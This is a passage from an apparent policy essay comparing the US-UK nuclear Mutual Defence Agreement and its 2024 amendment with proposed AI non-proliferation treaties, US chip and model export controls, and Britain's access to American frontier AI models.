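Lord Goldsmith, who chaired the International Agreements Committee, told the Lords that Congress had 90 days of continuous session to review the amendment. The administration consults the relevant committees during the first 30 days, and Congress can pass a joint resolution of disapproval during the other 60. Under CRaG, Parliament had 21 sitting days. Biden sent Congress his formal determination, a joint memorandum from the Secretaries of Defense and Energy, and a classified addendum, whereas the UK government gave Parliament a short explanatory memorandum.

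The comparison exaggerates the difference in elapsed time. Parliament was in recess for much of the summer and early autumn, so its 21 sitting days took 89 calendar days. When Goldsmith spoke, 86 days after Biden's letter went to Congress, the Ministry of Defence had already indicated that the congressional review was over. So part of the 90 days must have come before the letter, or the two periods must have overlapped.

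Scrutiny in London was weak mainly because the committee could do little in the time it had. Hannay said that the recesses had left it unable to organise proper evidence sessions before drafting its report. It held one session, with three officials, on 8 October, and heard from no minister or outside witness. A week later it drew the amendment to the special attention of the House, and peers debated it on 23 October, the last day on which either House could object.

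The longer American procedure also does not prove that Congress examined the amendment closely. Pitt-Rashid expected Congress to treat the change as "a relatively straightforward procedural update". Four senators, two of them Republicans, proposed extending the agreement through the annual defence bill, which suggests that the amendment had support in both parties.

Only the Commons could have blocked ratification in Britain, but Parliament's timeline shows a debate in the Lords and none in the Commons. Seven MPs had asked for a debate on 2 September in Early Day Motion 123. MPs use early day motions to publicise an opinion, and the motions rarely lead to a debate. Of the 27 MPs who eventually signed, 12 did so after the period for objecting had ended. Chalmers thought the change was uncontroversial mainly because of the Russian threat's effect on Britain's nuclear debate.

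At the evidence session, Pitt-Rashid described many of the changes as "housekeeping" and expected Congress to see the amendment in the same way. Boateng asked whether he regarded a reduction in the House's ability to scrutinise the agreement as mere housekeeping. Pitt-Rashid first denied any reduction, then agreed that the amendment "removes a procedural opportunity". When Boateng pressed him again, he withdrew the term "housekeeping".

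Peers also asked why the deadline had to be removed. Pitt-Rashid said there was "no programmatic reason" to revisit the transfers on a fixed date, and that deleting the deadline brought Article III bis into line with the rest of the MDA. Lord Anderson asked what harm there would be in keeping it. Pitt-Rashid thought the Americans would not react well, but conceded that keeping it would be no great disadvantage. Two weeks later Coaker told the Lords that both governments had considered the deletion a priority. He too gave no operational reason, and cited the "maturity and trust" in the relationship. Chalmers's explanation is more convincing, because avoiding a future renegotiation is a concrete benefit to Britain.

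Pitt-Rashid had a reasonable defence on scrutiny. Most treaties come before Parliament once, when the government agrees them, and he offered to return whenever the committee wished. The earlier renewals had not produced much scrutiny either. But at each deadline ministers had to lay a document before Parliament, and critics had a date to organise around. This matters more for the MDA than for most treaties because so much of the work under it is secret.

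Coaker promised that future amendments falling under CRaG would come to Parliament in the normal way. According to the Ministry of Defence's memorandum, this promise covers only amendments that require ratification, and the two governments will decide for each amendment how they consent to be bound. They can also now update the MDA's information-security definitions by written agreement, and a new clause expressly allows them to make implementing instruments. Some of the small revisions that used to accompany a renewal may therefore no longer need a treaty.

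Congress seems to have lost its regular review as well, since amendments to the agreement also triggered that review. Lord German asked whether American oversight would change, and Pitt-Rashid did not know.

### The request for a report every ten years

The committee did not oppose making the agreement permanent. It asked the government to report to Parliament every ten years on the MDA's progress and operation, according to UK Parliament's *UK’s nuclear deterrence capabilities examined by Lords Committee* (2024). Hannay told the Lords that ten years was a long way off, "but infinity is a bit longer". He had raised the idea at the evidence session, where Pitt-Rashid agreed that such a report would not conflict with any British obligation to the United States.

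Coaker replied that the government was "in principle" content to explore how to satisfy the committee's intent, and promised a formal response. His reply was friendly but committed the government to very little. Anderson had pointed out in the same debate that a minister's assurance is fundamentally different from a statutory duty. Even a firm promise would have to last through several changes of government, since a report ten years after the amendment would be due in 2034.

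The formal reply, UK Parliament's *Government response Scrutiny of International Agreements* (2025), is dated 17 December 2024, and Parliament published it on 10 January 2025. The House of Lords International Agreements Committee raised the matter again with the defence secretary on 8 January, in its *Letter from the Chair to the Rt Hon John Healey MP* (2025). The amendment had already been in force for a month when the government replied, so Parliament could no longer make anything the response offered a condition of ratification.

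The committee later examined treaty scrutiny in general, and the Lords debated its findings in March 2026. One speaker called it "frankly impossible" to thoroughly review a significant treaty within the CRaG deadline, according to Westminster Brief's *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)*. The same speaker noted that governments since Brexit had voluntarily given Parliament longer to consider free trade agreements. Ministers could have done the same for the MDA without changing the law.

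### Whether permanence strengthens the Article VI case

Early Day Motion 123 based its charge under Articles I and VI on what it called the agreement's "indefinite commitment". Permanence adds nothing to the charge under Article I, because that article allows or forbids a transfer regardless of how long such transfers may continue.

The point is stronger under Article VI, because that article concerns what states intend and attempt. Singh and Chinkin had used the 2004 renewal as evidence that Britain meant to keep its weapons. A ten-year extension was compatible with a plan to review those weapons when it ended, but an agreement with no end date suggests no such plan. The governments adopted it 24 years after promising the complete elimination of their arsenals. London CND's *Mutual Defence Agreement becomes a permanent nuclear pact* makes the political version of this argument, calling the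 extension a further step in perpetuating the British arsenal.

Critics can quote Biden's letter, in which he told Congress that Britain intends to maintain viable nuclear forces "into the foreseeable future" and that helping it do so was in America's national interest. Coaker, however, assured the Lords that the MDA does not commit Britain to possessing nuclear weapons indefinitely.

The two statements are compatible, because Biden was describing British policy and Coaker was describing what the MDA requires. Coaker was right about the agreement, since nothing in it obliges Britain to own a warhead. A British government that decided to disarm could stop asking for parts without American consent, and an unused agreement would not prevent it from disarming. Ending the MDA itself would require American consent, which Coaker did not mention when he said that the amendment preserved the parties'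 right to terminate "in accordance with its terms".

His assurance does not address the stronger form of the complaint, which is about intention. A government may be free to give up its weapons and still show no sign of wanting to. Biden's sentence is better evidence about intention than the removal of the expiry date, but President Bush had told Congress much the same in 2004.

Critics also have to reconcile their argument with their own side's position on the NPT. Since the parties extended that treaty indefinitely in 1995, supporters of disarmament have insisted that the extension gave the five nuclear-weapon states no right to keep their weapons indefinitely. If an indefinite NPT does not imply indefinite possession, it is hard to argue that an indefinite MDA does. Critics can reply that the NPT contains a duty to negotiate disarmament, while the MDA exists to support weapons programmes.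 That difference is real, but it also existed when the MDA's transfer provisions had an expiry date. Most of the agreement, including the exchange of weapon designs, had no expiry date even while Britain was cutting its arsenal after the Cold War.

Hannay told the Lords that the committee had found the amended MDA consistent with Britain's obligations under the NPT. The finding carries little independent weight because the committee had heard only from officials. Verdirame agreed with the finding, and his legal expertise gives his view more weight, though he had also been the government's advocate on Article VI.

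On balance, removing the expiry date slightly strengthens the Article VI case as evidence of British and American intentions, but it does not turn a lawful agreement into a breach. It also ends the renewals, when the two governments had to decide again whether to continue the transfers and critics could ask how that decision fitted a promise to pursue disarmament. The governments still decide on every shipment, so they cannot claim that the amendment compels any of them, but they now make those decisions in private.

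## Non-proliferation proposals for AI and the access allies have now

No treaty like the NPT restricts advanced AI. Researchers have proposed ways to limit it that borrow from the nuclear model to different degrees. The United States, home to the companies with the strongest models, has started to decide which foreigners may use them. Britain has often had early access to those models, but on much weaker terms than for its supplies under the MDA.

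### Keeping AI from terrorists and pariah states

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), makes the nuclear comparison explicit. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They are concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and with weaker systems that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure.

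Some non-proliferation proposals for AI would have governments treat advanced AI chips much as they treat enriched uranium. Chips suit such control because they are physical objects, few companies can make them, and the amount of computing used in training largely determines how capable a model is. A seller would need a licence that identified the chips, the buyer and any planned resale, and officers would visit to check that the chips were at their recorded locations. Companies with a good record might earn an exemption, provided they reported every resale or move. Governments would also guard model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has a copy can run it.

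These restrictions target terrorist groups and "small pariah states". The great powers would keep their chips and weights, but fear of sabotage would deter them from seeking sole control of superintelligence. A state that tried could expect its rivals to disable the project with cyberattacks or, at the extreme, strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a treaty to halt development would work. They argue that armed forces want the capabilities a halt would forbid, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

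They write that the NPT united powers to keep fissile material out of terrorists' hands. That is a loose account of a treaty mainly concerned with which states would have the bomb, and it makes the precedent look less contentious than it was. Many governments objected to a lasting division between states, whereas hardly any object to keeping uranium from terrorists. The same objection would arise as soon as someone had to decide which countries counted as pariahs.

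The proposal is a strategy for governments, not a draft treaty, so it has no article on transfers between allies. But its licensing scheme would let the United States supply Britain and refuse others, and British buyers could qualify for exemptions. Access would depend largely on who the recipient was, as it does under the NPT's assistance clause.

### A halt that would bind the leading states

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a full draft agreement that would stop the leading states as well. The institute, an American group, expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in every other country.

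The draft would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their hardware in a monitored facility.

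Under these limits, neither the United States nor China could train another model on the scale of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. No state would have the position that the NPT gives the five nuclear-weapon states, because the United States and China would have to stop building the restricted technology too. Their privilege would be to run the agreement, as the first members of an Executive Council that could admit others later. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead in AI under their plan, and that the political will for the plan does not yet exist.

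The outline of the agreement includes export controls on chips and the inputs needed to make them, and suggests access to AI infrastructure as a reward for joining, so members could be better supplied than outsiders. But it doesn't describe privileged transfers like those the MDA allows, where some members of a regime may pass restricted technology to a chosen ally while other members go without. There would also be less to transfer, since nobody could train a new model above the limit.

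Existing models are a possible exception. The plan would let people keep using current AI, and its outline limits training, chips and research, but not who may hold the weights of an existing model. A company's best unpublished model from before the halt might remain among the most capable in the world for years, so sharing it with Britain alone could be a considerable favour.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a similar cap on training, with the NATO states and China as signatories, and asks how such an agreement should end. None of the eight precedents Finke surveyed, including the NPT, sets conditions for ending the whole treaty. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify when development could safely resume. A state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, compared with three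 in the NPT. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about that long, and a country outside the agreement might match it.

Finke also sees a drawback in expiry dates, and the history of the MDA supports the point. Everyone with an interest in the decision knows when it is due and can organise to influence it. For the MDA, those people were mostly campaigners with little money, but for an AI agreement they would include some of the richest companies in the world, which could also prepare to resume training on the day the limits lapsed.

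### The American chip rule of January 2025

The United States nearly wrote a list of favoured states into its law on AI. A Commerce Department regulation of January 2025, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three tiers. Britain and 17 other allies and partners could buy advanced chips with few limits. Most countries faced caps, and those under American arms embargoes, including China, could buy almost none. The rule also controlled the export of model weights.

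The top tier was too short-lived to be of much use to its members. In May 2025, before most of the requirements took effect, the department announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. More than a year later, the law firm Mayer Brown described the government's policy as one of non-enforcement in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), so at least part of the rule seems to have remained formally in place without being enforced.

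The closest thing to a successor is the AI Exports Program, which promotes sales of American AI abroad instead of ranking the countries that buy it. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the program could end up approving deals that companies would have made anyway.

Britain was never a party to the diffusion rule. It did not negotiate its place in the top tier and had no right to object when the United States abandoned the tiers.

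### The US–UK technology agreement of September 2025

Britain and the United States negotiated the Tech Prosperity Deal, an informal memorandum of understanding in which they said they would run joint AI research, develop common standards and promote exports of data centres and AI models. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that the deal fell through almost immediately. The two governments disagreed over online safety rules, British restrictions on American farm products and a 2 per cent tax on the British revenues of large digital companies.

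Talks had restarted by February 2026 but stalled over the tax and online safety, and in late October Kirkwood still called the revival partial. Companies had announced £31 billion of investment alongside the deal but have since abandoned some of their pledges. The American government could use AI cooperation as leverage in a trade dispute because suspending the deal broke no legal obligation. Malcolm Chalmers welcomed the removal of this kind of leverage from the MDA in 2024.

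In September 2026 the two countries announced a further partnership, on defence (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA*, 2026). The partnership joins a Ministry of Defence taskforce with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to work on AI systems that both countries' forces can use together, including for protecting infrastructure (Business Quarter, *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure*, 2026). It somewhat resembles the Joint Working Groups under the MDA, although making two forces' systems compatible is a smaller step than sharing the design of a weapon.

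### The export order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for testing the most capable new models. A participating developer would give the American government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other "trusted partners". A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* adds that the government could help choose those partners. The threshold for covering a model is classified, as the Royal United Services Institute points out in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

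Ten days later Howard Lutnick, the Commerce secretary, sent the AI company Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could have access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had found a way round the safeguards on Fable 5, which raised fears that hackers could use it. The letter applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company could not separate foreign nationals from its other users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it was complying, but that the weakness was minor and other public models could find the same software flaws.

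The letter made no exception for allies. In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had helped check the safeguards now in question. Under the letter, its British staff counted as foreign nationals and had no more right to use the model than a user in China.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption letter, quoted in Reddie (2026), *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, covered the listed organisations, "their foreign national employees" and Anthropic's own. Anthropic said the organisations approved at that stage were American and ran or defended critical infrastructure. A British engineer at one of them could therefore use Mythos 5, although the British government apparently could not.

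The government lifted the controls a few days later. Fable 5 was back online worldwide on 1 July, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Mythos 5 remained available only to American organisations at first. Anthropic promised to "coordinate with the government" on extending access to international partners, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

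Unlike the testing scheme, the letter had the force of law, but its legal basis was doubtful. It relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, which is a weak basis for denying a model to Canadians. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology or source code, is not an export. Mayer Brown notes that a bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog discusses the same problem with treating access to a model as an export.

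A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. But the letter was effective while it lasted, and a government does not need a strong legal case if it can shut off a model first and defend itself in court later.

### Britain's access to unreleased models

The AI Security Institute, which Britain set up in 2023, is the best example of privileged access. Leading American companies have let it test models before their public release. The arrangement is voluntary and gives the institute much less than the MDA gives British weapon designers, since testing a model does not require a copy of its weights or an explanation of how to build another.

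In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official gave the reason as "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld a newer model, Mythos 5.1, from the institute. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) connects the request to American worries about cybersecurity. The government wanted to secure its own systems before its partners received models that could find flaws in those systems.

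That is a reasonable aim, and a short delay would not have harmed Britain much if it had still received the models before their release. But the request had no published limits, and the companies had good commercial reasons to comply after what happened in June.

The administration reversed its position within about three weeks. Citing the Telegraph, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported on 12 October that companies could again give the institute early access. The reversal restored permission but gave Britain no right to the models. The American framework for new models was still unpublished the next day, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed it as uncertain whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

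American testers have somewhat firmer terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* reports that, under earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, a US standards agency was to receive major new models before and after release. The European Union has gone further. Its AI Act gives the EU's AI Office the legal power to demand information from developers and evaluate their general-purpose models. RUSI reports that companies are reluctant to open their models to the office because it is a regulator. Britain's institute has no such power over companies, which may be one reason they have been willing to give it early access.

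### How this access differs from the MDA

| Arrangement | Legal form | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon parts and materials under the MDA | Treaty | Both states must agree to end it, but either can refuse the next shipment |
| Top tier of the 2025 chip rule | American regulation | The United States |
| Technology agreement of September 2025 | Informal memorandum | Either government |
| Pre-release testing by the AI Security Institute | Voluntary arrangement with companies | The company; the American government has also stopped it by request |
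| Ordinary use of American models | Contract with the company | The company, under its terms; the American government, by export order |

In law the MDA is clearly the most secure of these arrangements. In practice the gap is narrower, because the United States can refuse a shipment. If it did, Britain would still own the parts and material it had received and know what American scientists had told it, and its existing warheads would not immediately stop working. By contrast, when Anthropic disabled its models in June, British users kept only what the models had already produced for them. Reddie explains that the weights of such models normally stay on servers in the United States, so users abroad can only use the models remotely.

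An ally could protect itself by holding a copy of the weights. None of the arrangements described here gives Britain a copy of the leading American models' weights, and a government that delayed testing because it worried about foreign hackers would probably be slow to agree to share them.

The MDA is also an agreement between governments, whereas Britain's access to AI depends on private companies that the American government can direct. Those companies may want to help. Anthropic publicly told the government that it wanted its foreign customers back. But the companies must obey American law, and Britain has no treaty it could invoke against an American order.

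Writers on AI usually look to the NPT for a precedent, not to the MDA. Finke's eight treaties include the NPT but not the MDA, and Hendrycks and colleagues draw on the NPT and the export-control groups that grew up around it. They have good reason to study a treaty that restricts a technology, but Britain's present position on AI is more like its nuclear position before 1958, when it depended on whatever the United States chose to share.

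RUSI reports that soon after the June order, a group of companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Britain's hydrogen bomb helped to reopen American nuclear cooperation in 1958, but a British AI model could have the same effect only if it came much closer to the American ones than any Britain has now.

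## How a treaty on AI could treat transfers between favoured states

Britain's access to American AI models depends on decisions by the United States and the companies that make the models. A treaty could make that access more secure. If it allowed only a few states to develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, its drafters would have to decide what those states could give an ally. The NPT's drafters faced the same question in the 1960s and mostly left the answer out of the text, which is why governments and lawyers still argue about the MDA.

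Except where a named source makes the point, the lessons below are inferences from the nuclear record.

### Objects or assistance

The NPT restricts transfers in one clause and assistance in another, and the MDA falls under neither. But because the treaty never defined "nuclear weapon", critics could argue that a full set of parts amounts to one.

A ban on listed objects is the easier kind to enforce, because inspectors can count objects such as chips. Most of the controls on chips and model weights that Hendrycks and colleagues propose are of this kind. But such a ban doesn't cover the knowledge of how to train a model, which may help an ally just as much.

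A ban on assistance would cover transfers of knowledge. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues forbids parties from assisting prohibited AI research, including by funding, hosting, teaching, publishing or supplying chips. In an example from their commentary, a company in one country has an employee in a second who operates chips in a third, and each of the three governments would be responsible for stopping its part of the work. The clause has no exception for help to a favoured state, so an equivalent of the MDA for that research would be illegal. The ban's breadth is a weakness, because teaching and publishing are ordinary university work and officials would constantly have to rule on which research it covered.

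A drafter could combine the two approaches to close the gap that the MDA relies on. The clause might forbid transferring a listed item "or substantially everything needed to produce one" to any recipient. Those words would have settled the argument about sets of warhead parts. The United States would probably have rejected them in 1968 because it intended to keep helping Britain.

The draft by Scher and colleagues also avoids the problem of definition by presuming that any unauthorised training above its limits is an attempt to create superintelligence. An accuser would only have to show how much computing a project used, not what the finished model could do.

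### The status of the recipient

Under the NPT's assistance clause, whether a state may receive help depends on its history, which is why the United States may help Britain. Non-aligned governments never persuaded a Review Conference to forbid such help, and the treaty's openly different treatment of two classes of state remains a grievance.

An AI treaty could make its rules on transfers depend on membership, which a state can change by joining. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, sales of AI chips between parties would normally be approved and sales to outsiders normally refused. Equipment for making chips would be harder to get, because it stays useful for many years while chips last only a few. Each transfer of equipment would need the consensus of the Executive Council, which would consider whether the recipient might divert it or leave the agreement.

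As a founding member of the Council, China could veto an American sale of chipmaking equipment to Britain. No third state has a comparable veto over the MDA. Permitted states that wanted to keep supplying their allies would probably not accept a rival's veto, but they might accept a duty to notify. The same draft requires 14 days' notice to its technical body before any planned transfer of AI chips. A clause for privileged transfers could require notice to every party, with a description of the goods and the reason for sending them.

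### Whether permission expires

The NPT has no expiry date, and since 2024 neither has any part of the MDA. Like the old deadline in Article III bis, an expiry date in an AI treaty would give legislatures a chance to object and the supplier a chance to bargain.

A treaty with permitted states could make its ban on AI permanent but let each permission to supply an ally lapse after, say, two years, unless the supplier renewed it and told the other parties why. The MDA's ten-year periods would be far too long, because a leading AI model can lose its lead within months. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would have unlimited duration, with a review conference every three years instead of the NPT's five, and they suggest that even three years may prove too long.

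A deadline works best for things an ally needs continuously, such as new chips or remote access. It does little about things the ally already has, such as the American parts that Britain would have kept if Article III bis had lapsed. An AI treaty could require an ally to delete a model's weights when permission lapsed, but no inspector could be sure that the ally had deleted every copy.

The ally would also want protection against a sudden loss of supply. A possible model is the MDA's rule that either state must give a year's notice before ending the exchange of information.

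### A duty of restraint

The duty to negotiate in Article VI of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* sets no timetable and no limit on weapons, so Singh and Chinkin could only infer a contradiction from what renewing the MDA suggested about British intentions. It is hard for a state to break such a vague duty, or to prove that it has kept it.

A treaty on AI could instead cap the computing power that each permitted state used for frontier training, and count an ally's use of supplied chips against the supplier's own allowance. Continued transfers could not then quietly undermine the duty of restraint, because the ally's use of the chips would reduce the training the supplier could do itself. Drafters who wanted exchanges between permitted states to continue freely could explicitly exempt them from the duty. That would at least be honest, although excluded states might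 refuse to sign.

Somebody would still have to judge compliance, and the NPT has no procedure for that. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give an accused party 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it, after which the accuser could take it to the Executive Council. But the Council acts by consensus, so it apparently could not find the United States or China in breach without that country's agreement.

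### One offer under three rules

Suppose a permitted state offers an ally a shipment of chips, remote use of its best model, a copy of the model's weights, its training methods and a team of its engineers. Three kinds of rule might apply:

- A rule on objects forbids giving anyone the weights of a frontier model, or control over one.
- A rule on assistance forbids helping an excluded state to develop or acquire a frontier model.
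- A rule on resulting capability sets a ceiling for each class of state, higher for permitted ones, and forbids any transfer that would lift the recipient above its ceiling.

The table applies each rule on its own.

| Offer | Objects: either ally | Assistance: permitted ally | Assistance: excluded ally | Capability: permitted ally | Capability: excluded ally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Allowed | Allowed | Barred if for frontier training | Allowed up to its ceiling | Allowed in small numbers |
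| Remote use | Allowed, if the supplier keeps control | Allowed | Allowed, unless it helps to build a model | Allowed up to its ceiling | Depends on whether borrowed capability counts |
| Model weights | Barred | Allowed | Barred | Allowed up to its ceiling | Barred |
| Training methods | Allowed | Allowed | Barred | Allowed up to its ceiling, but hard to measure | Barred if they make frontier training possible |
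| Seconded engineers | Allowed | Allowed | Barred if they work on frontier models | Allowed up to its ceiling, but hard to measure | Barred if they make frontier training possible |

A treaty that copied the NPT would combine the rules on objects and assistance. A permitted ally could then have everything on the list except the weights, and use the chips, methods and engineers to train a similar model itself. Britain is in a similar position under the MDA, which excludes only the finished warhead.

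Chip transfers show why a capability rule needs numbers. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about two years for a training run of 10²⁴ operations. At the same rate, about 12,000 of them could complete a run of 10²⁶ in roughly 100 days. The American rule of January 2025 controlled model weights starting at 10²⁶ operations, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). By that standard, a shipment of 50 chips would be harmless, but 12,000 would not.

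That limit would soon become too loose. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen to about a third each year. If the trend continued, 4,000 chips would do the same job after one year and about 1,300 after two. A treaty would have to keep lowering its limit on chips to go on forbidding the same capability.

Under the assistance rule, the purpose of the chips matters, as it does for uranium. An excluded ally might obtain chips for weather forecasting and later use them to train a frontier model. Article III of the NPT addresses a similar risk by allowing states to supply specialised nuclear equipment for peaceful purposes only if the recipient's material is under inspection. A supplier of AI chips could also make inspection a condition of supply.

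Remote use lets an ally benefit from a model without receiving a copy of its weights. Similarly, Article V of the NPT promised states without nuclear weapons the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions at low cost, while Article I stopped them from receiving the explosives. Whether remote use would break a capability rule depends on whether the rule covers what an ally can do today or only what it could do alone. An ally that remotely uses a model to find flaws in software has that ability only until the supplier disconnects it. Remote use therefore matters almost as much as a copy of the weights under the first kind of rule, but much less under the second.

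The United States has already moved towards judging models by what they can do. Mayer Brown suggests that the US order to Anthropic in June 2026 may have been aimed at the models' ability to help with cyberattacks, rather than at AI models in general. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026) reports that the executive order of the same month directs national security agencies to build a classified test of cyber capability, and that developers may ask whether an unreleased model meets the threshold. A treaty could not easily use a classified test, since the other parties could not check the result.

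Remote use can also become assistance, because an ally could train its own model on the answers or ask the supplier's model to help design a new one. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were not obviously able to contribute much to AI research, and warned that monitoring how people use a model is harder than detecting the training of a new one. Models have improved greatly since, so drafters should now assume that unrestricted access to a frontier model is a form of technical help.

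Both the object rule and the assistance rule forbid transferring model weights to an excluded ally. For a permitted ally, whether the transfer is allowed depends on which rule the drafters chose. The American rule of 2025 let companies based in the United States and certain allied countries export controlled weights without a licence, except to countries under arms embargoes. This made it easier for those companies to run their models abroad, but it did not entitle an allied government to a copy of the weights.

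The object rule does not cover training methods or engineers, although they may be the most valuable part of the offer. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. They quote the head of an Amazon research laboratory, who would have trusted fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. If these estimates are right, an ally might gain more from ten well-chosen engineers than from thousands of chips.

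A capability rule would work badly here, because nobody can measure how much a team has taught its hosts until the hosts train a model. The assistance rule is better suited to people because it forbids helping, whatever the result. American export law already works this way in part, since it can treat telling a foreigner about controlled technology as an export, even if the conversation takes place in the United States.

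### Where the nuclear analogy fails

The NPT can forbid transferring a finished warhead because a warhead is recognisably different from its parts. Model weights have no such dividing line, since a trained model is both a finished product and the starting material for other models. Scher and colleagues therefore set a separate limit on further training of existing models, at 10²³ operations. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and companies had released the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using those models, and their draft is meant only to prevent large changes to them.

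Rules that depend on quantity also fail for model weights, because weights can be copied. The MDA's rule on mixed uranium, which requires Britain only to keep an equivalent amount, could not be applied to weights, because no amount of one model is equivalent to another. Handing over plutonium reduces a state's own stock, which makes the state careful, but a state that hands over weights keeps its own copy. A thief also needs to reach only one of the copies.

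The MDA's little-noticed rules on inventions would be easier to apply to AI. When the recipient uses the supplier's information or material to make an invention, Article IX of the current text, the *Agreement for Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defense*, generally gives the supplier the rights to it in the supplier's own country and a licence to use it for government purposes elsewhere. Both governments must also review anything derived from exchanged information before anyone publishes it. An AI treaty could similarly treat every model derived from supplied weights as if the supplier had sent it directly, so that the ally could not escape the conditions by retraining and renaming the model.

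A more basic difference is that private companies own the leading AI models, sell access to foreigners every day and employ foreign engineers. The NPT does not mention private firms, and the same omission would be serious in a treaty on AI. Even the draft by Scher and colleagues leaves companies some discretion. Under its testing provisions, a party gains access to a model it did not train only if the model's owner agrees, so a company could favour one country without any decision by its own government.

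Governments can take that decision away from companies, but they may do so in secret. Under pressure from the Trump administration, OpenAI confirmed in June 2026 that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Just Security explains that the Commerce Department does not publish the kind of letter it appears to have used against Anthropic. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) adds that the administration reportedly completed its framework for frontier models in August but declined to publish it. Under such arrangements, other parties to a treaty could not tell which allies had received what. The treaty would have to require each permitted state to license and report its companies' transfers.

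AI also has no event like the nuclear test before 1 January 1967 that separates one class of state from another under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. AI capability rises by degrees and belongs mainly to companies. A treaty could set a fixed threshold for scores on a capability test or for training compute, but more countries would cross it every year. It could instead name the permitted states, as Scher and colleagues do for the first two members of their Executive Council. The list would be stable, but the drafters would have no neutral fact like a test date to justify it.

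Openly released models make the privilege short-lived. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) measured how long ago the best public closed model had reached the score of the best model with downloadable weights. On 3 December 2026 the lag was 93 days for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The lag is longer for cyber capabilities, at six to seven months, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

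An excluded state could therefore download, for free, a model close to the one a favoured ally had received a few months earlier. No non-nuclear-weapon state could get a warhead that way. These figures may understate the ally's advantage, because Raschka compares only public models and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A few months can also matter a great deal, as American officials evidently thought when they delayed British testing in September 2026.

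The American rule of 2025 exempted openly released weights because it could not control what anyone could download. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even if its training had passed the 10²⁶ threshold. The controls would therefore have covered fewer existing models as open ones improved. For a treaty's privileges to last, it would have to stop companies in every permitted state, including China, from releasing frontier weights. That ban would make the treaty more effective, but it would also give excluded states more to resent.

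### Whether exceptions for allies help or harm

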